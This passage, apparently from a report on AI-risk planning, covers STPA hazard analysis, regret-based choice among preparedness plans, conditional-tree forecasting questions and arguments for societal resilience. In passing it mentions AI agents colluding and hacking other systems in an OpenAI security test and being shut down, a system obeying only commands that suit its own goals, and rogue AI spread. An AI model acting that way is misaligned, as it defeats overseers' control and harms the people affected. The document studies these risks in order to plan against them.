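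The manager sees nothing unusual, because the caseworkers still review 100 cases a week and reverse 10 of them. But the system is now wrongly suspending 40 families a week. No part has broken, since the AI system is as accurate as before, the caseworkers make no mistakes, and the weekly report is correct. An engineer who listed each part and how it could fail might think of an overloaded office, but the list wouldn't prompt the idea. STPA does, because the people using it have to ask when a correct command could come too late.

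The city could solve this by automatically resuming payments if nobody has reviewed a suspension within two weeks. This rule would work just as well if a recession or a software update had caused the surge.

STPA can miss hazards too, because people can analyze only what they have drawn. OpenAI meant each agent in its security test to work alone, so a diagram made in June 2026 would probably have shown no line between agents. Without that line, nobody would have asked what the agents might tell each other. Barrett and colleagues leave out agents that collude across different systems, and say that no method of hazard analysis guarantees a complete list.

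The analysis also depends on which losses the analysts list. If the city's analysts list evictions but not citizens losing the ability to change the rules, they could design a benefit office that pays everyone on time and ignores what voters want. A drawing also can't show what an AI system is trying to do. Barrett and colleagues include the case of a system that obeys only commands that suit its own goals, but analysts would need other evidence to tell whether they had such a system.

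Earlier users of STPA found hazards that other methods had missed. But Barrett and colleagues didn't compare it with any alternative, and they consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI systems more capable than people.

### Choosing a plan when the list is incomplete

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recommends identifying both measures that suit a broad class of risks and measures that block one step on a particular path. A government with a limited budget still has to choose between them, and it could do so by comparing how much it would regret each choice.

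*Regret* is how much worse a plan turns out in a given scenario than the best available plan would have. Shell's planners used the idea to judge the cost of preparing too early. A cautious planner can pick the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

A hypothetical government has money for one of three plans. The numbers below are invented and measure total harm, including the cost of the plan, so lower is better. The number in brackets is the regret.

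| Plan | A rogue AI system spreads | AI services fail for months | No disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI companies' computers | 20 (0) | 90 (60) | 10 (0) | 60 |
| Stockpile food, fuel and generators | 50 (30) | 60 (30) | 20 (10) | 30 |
| Keep trained staff who can work without AI | 75 (55) | 30 (0) | 40 (30) | 55 |

The stockpile isn't the best plan in any of the three scenarios, but the cautious planner chooses it because it is never more than 30 points worse than the best.

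Suppose someone then adds gradual disempowerment as a fourth scenario. Protected computers and stockpiles do little against it. Trained staff help more, because institutions have a reason to listen to people they still need.

| Plan | Gradual disempowerment | Largest regret in all four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI companies' computers | 110 (60) | 60 |
| Stockpile food, fuel and generators | 110 (60) | 60 |
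| Keep trained staff who can work without AI | 50 (0) | 55 |

The planner now prefers to keep the staff because the stockpile's regret in the new scenario is more than 55. The planner would still have chosen the stockpile if it had been only 50 points worse than the staff in that scenario.

This rule ignores probability, so a very unlikely scenario can determine the choice. A planner who trusts probabilities can compare average harm instead. If the first three scenarios are equally likely and the fourth is impossible, securing the computers is best, with an average harm of 40 points, compared with 43 for the stockpile and 48 for the staff. If the fourth scenario has more than about a 12 percent chance and the other three equally share the rest, keeping the staff is best.

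Neither rule covers a scenario missing from the table. The stockpile looked like the most general of the three plans, but it stopped being the safest choice once the table included more scenarios. A plan that works in every listed scenario may still fail in one that nobody listed, as Britain's influenza plan did.

### Which questions would change people's minds

People who can't list every scenario may still be able to say what events would make them more or less worried. To test a way of asking them, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate and said by how much. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of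 such events, with the ultimate outcome at the end.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. They then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. A question's value is how much a forecaster expects that estimate to change after learning the answer.

Suppose you put the risk of extinction at 10 percent. An AI system might cause a certain kind of accident by 2030, which you consider 20 percent likely. If it happens, your estimate rises to 30 percent, and if it doesn't, your estimate falls to 5. In a simple version of the measure, the expected change is:

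0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points

An event that would raise your estimate to 90 percent would be far more dramatic. But if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, you almost certainly won't see it, and not seeing it would barely change your estimate, so the expected change is only about 0.16 percentage points.

McCaslin and colleagues also expressed each question's value as the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove. These were among the results:

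| Event | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.3% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic rights by 2030 | 3.6% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI system by 2050, at a cost of over $5 million | 1.6% |
| Best of the popular questions on two forecasting websites | 0.3% |

Questions about events up to 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, but even the best question would leave about 94 percent of the uncertainty unresolved. If that is roughly right, one event probably won't settle the argument about AI. The best question would also be a poor warning, since many people would have to die before anyone knew the answer.

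The question about basic rights is more useful for studying disempowerment. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems keep at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets affecting at least 1 percent of the population for more than a year. Today's indicators of gradual disempowerment lack such thresholds. But by the time 5 percent of citizens couldn't vote, disempowerment might already be far along.

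The July 2026 break-in comes close to the third event, because OpenAI shut down agents that had been hacking other systems. Whether it counts could depend on what the shutdown cost.

The study was small, and the forecasters made some of their judgments in a minute or less. The scores measure what forecasters expect to find convincing, which may differ from what predicts a catastrophe. The superforecasters, who were mostly skeptical of the danger, put more weight on harm that AI had already done, while the experts, most of whom were worried, put more on what AI could do and whether its goals matched ours. The ultimate question was about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. McCaslin and colleagues might have got different questions if they had asked about a future where billions of people survive without influence.

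### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that building resilience should take priority over betting on one scenario. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, but they know that many people disagree. They don't think anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it.

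A policy that suits one view of the future can do harm if another proves right. People who fear that a superintelligence could escape from any laboratory may want to restrict advanced AI to a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that everybody would then depend on those few, so one failure could do much more damage. They prefer measures that would help in many futures, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and better defenses against hacking. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) of RAND similarly thinks that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem and wants countries to make resilience central to their AI strategies.

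Resilience helps only people who get a chance to recover. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a contributor who describes *Gradual Disempowerment* as "our work" argues that other kinds of resilience mean nothing if humanity dies out. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect humanity to get no second try against a superintelligence, would presumably agree.

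Even a society that usually recovers from serious incidents could eventually fail to recover from one. If it faces 20 incidents and has a 98 percent chance of recovering from each, the chance that it recovers from all of them is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67 percent. Resilience still helps, because at 90 percent per incident the chance would be only 12 percent. But resilience can't replace efforts to reduce the number of incidents or to prevent the ones that allow no recovery.

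Gruetzemacher wants to prepare in advance so that people can recover from more incidents. For example, large power plants would keep a physical off switch that no computer can override. He proposes that experts draw up an "exhaustive list" of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and then protect each one. Such a list may be shorter than the reactor engineers' list of accidents, but nobody could prove it complete either.

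General precautions are also expensive, and they are hard to defend when nobody can say what they are for. Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically easier than slowing AI down, but he also reports that no country has acted on research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe. A minister who asks for emergency food stores has to explain why they matter more than underfunded hospitals. A vivid story is a better answer than "something might go wrong", even if it describes the wrong disaster.

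One compromise is to practice with scenarios without relying on them to predict the real crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used three scenarios to assess how well the American government could detect and respond to threats whose form and timing it didn't know. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the president's senior security advisers during an invented AI crisis. Officials could run several such exercises, each with a different cause, and first fund whatever they needed in all of them.

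Sometimes another danger justifies the expense. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for new diseases, all of which make sense for reasons unrelated to AI. The vaccine research that helped against COVID-19 likewise began with two other diseases. Precautions against gradual disempowerment are harder to justify this way. A city that keeps caseworkers who can run its benefit office without AI has to pay their salaries every year, and it can't point to a past disaster that they would have prevented.
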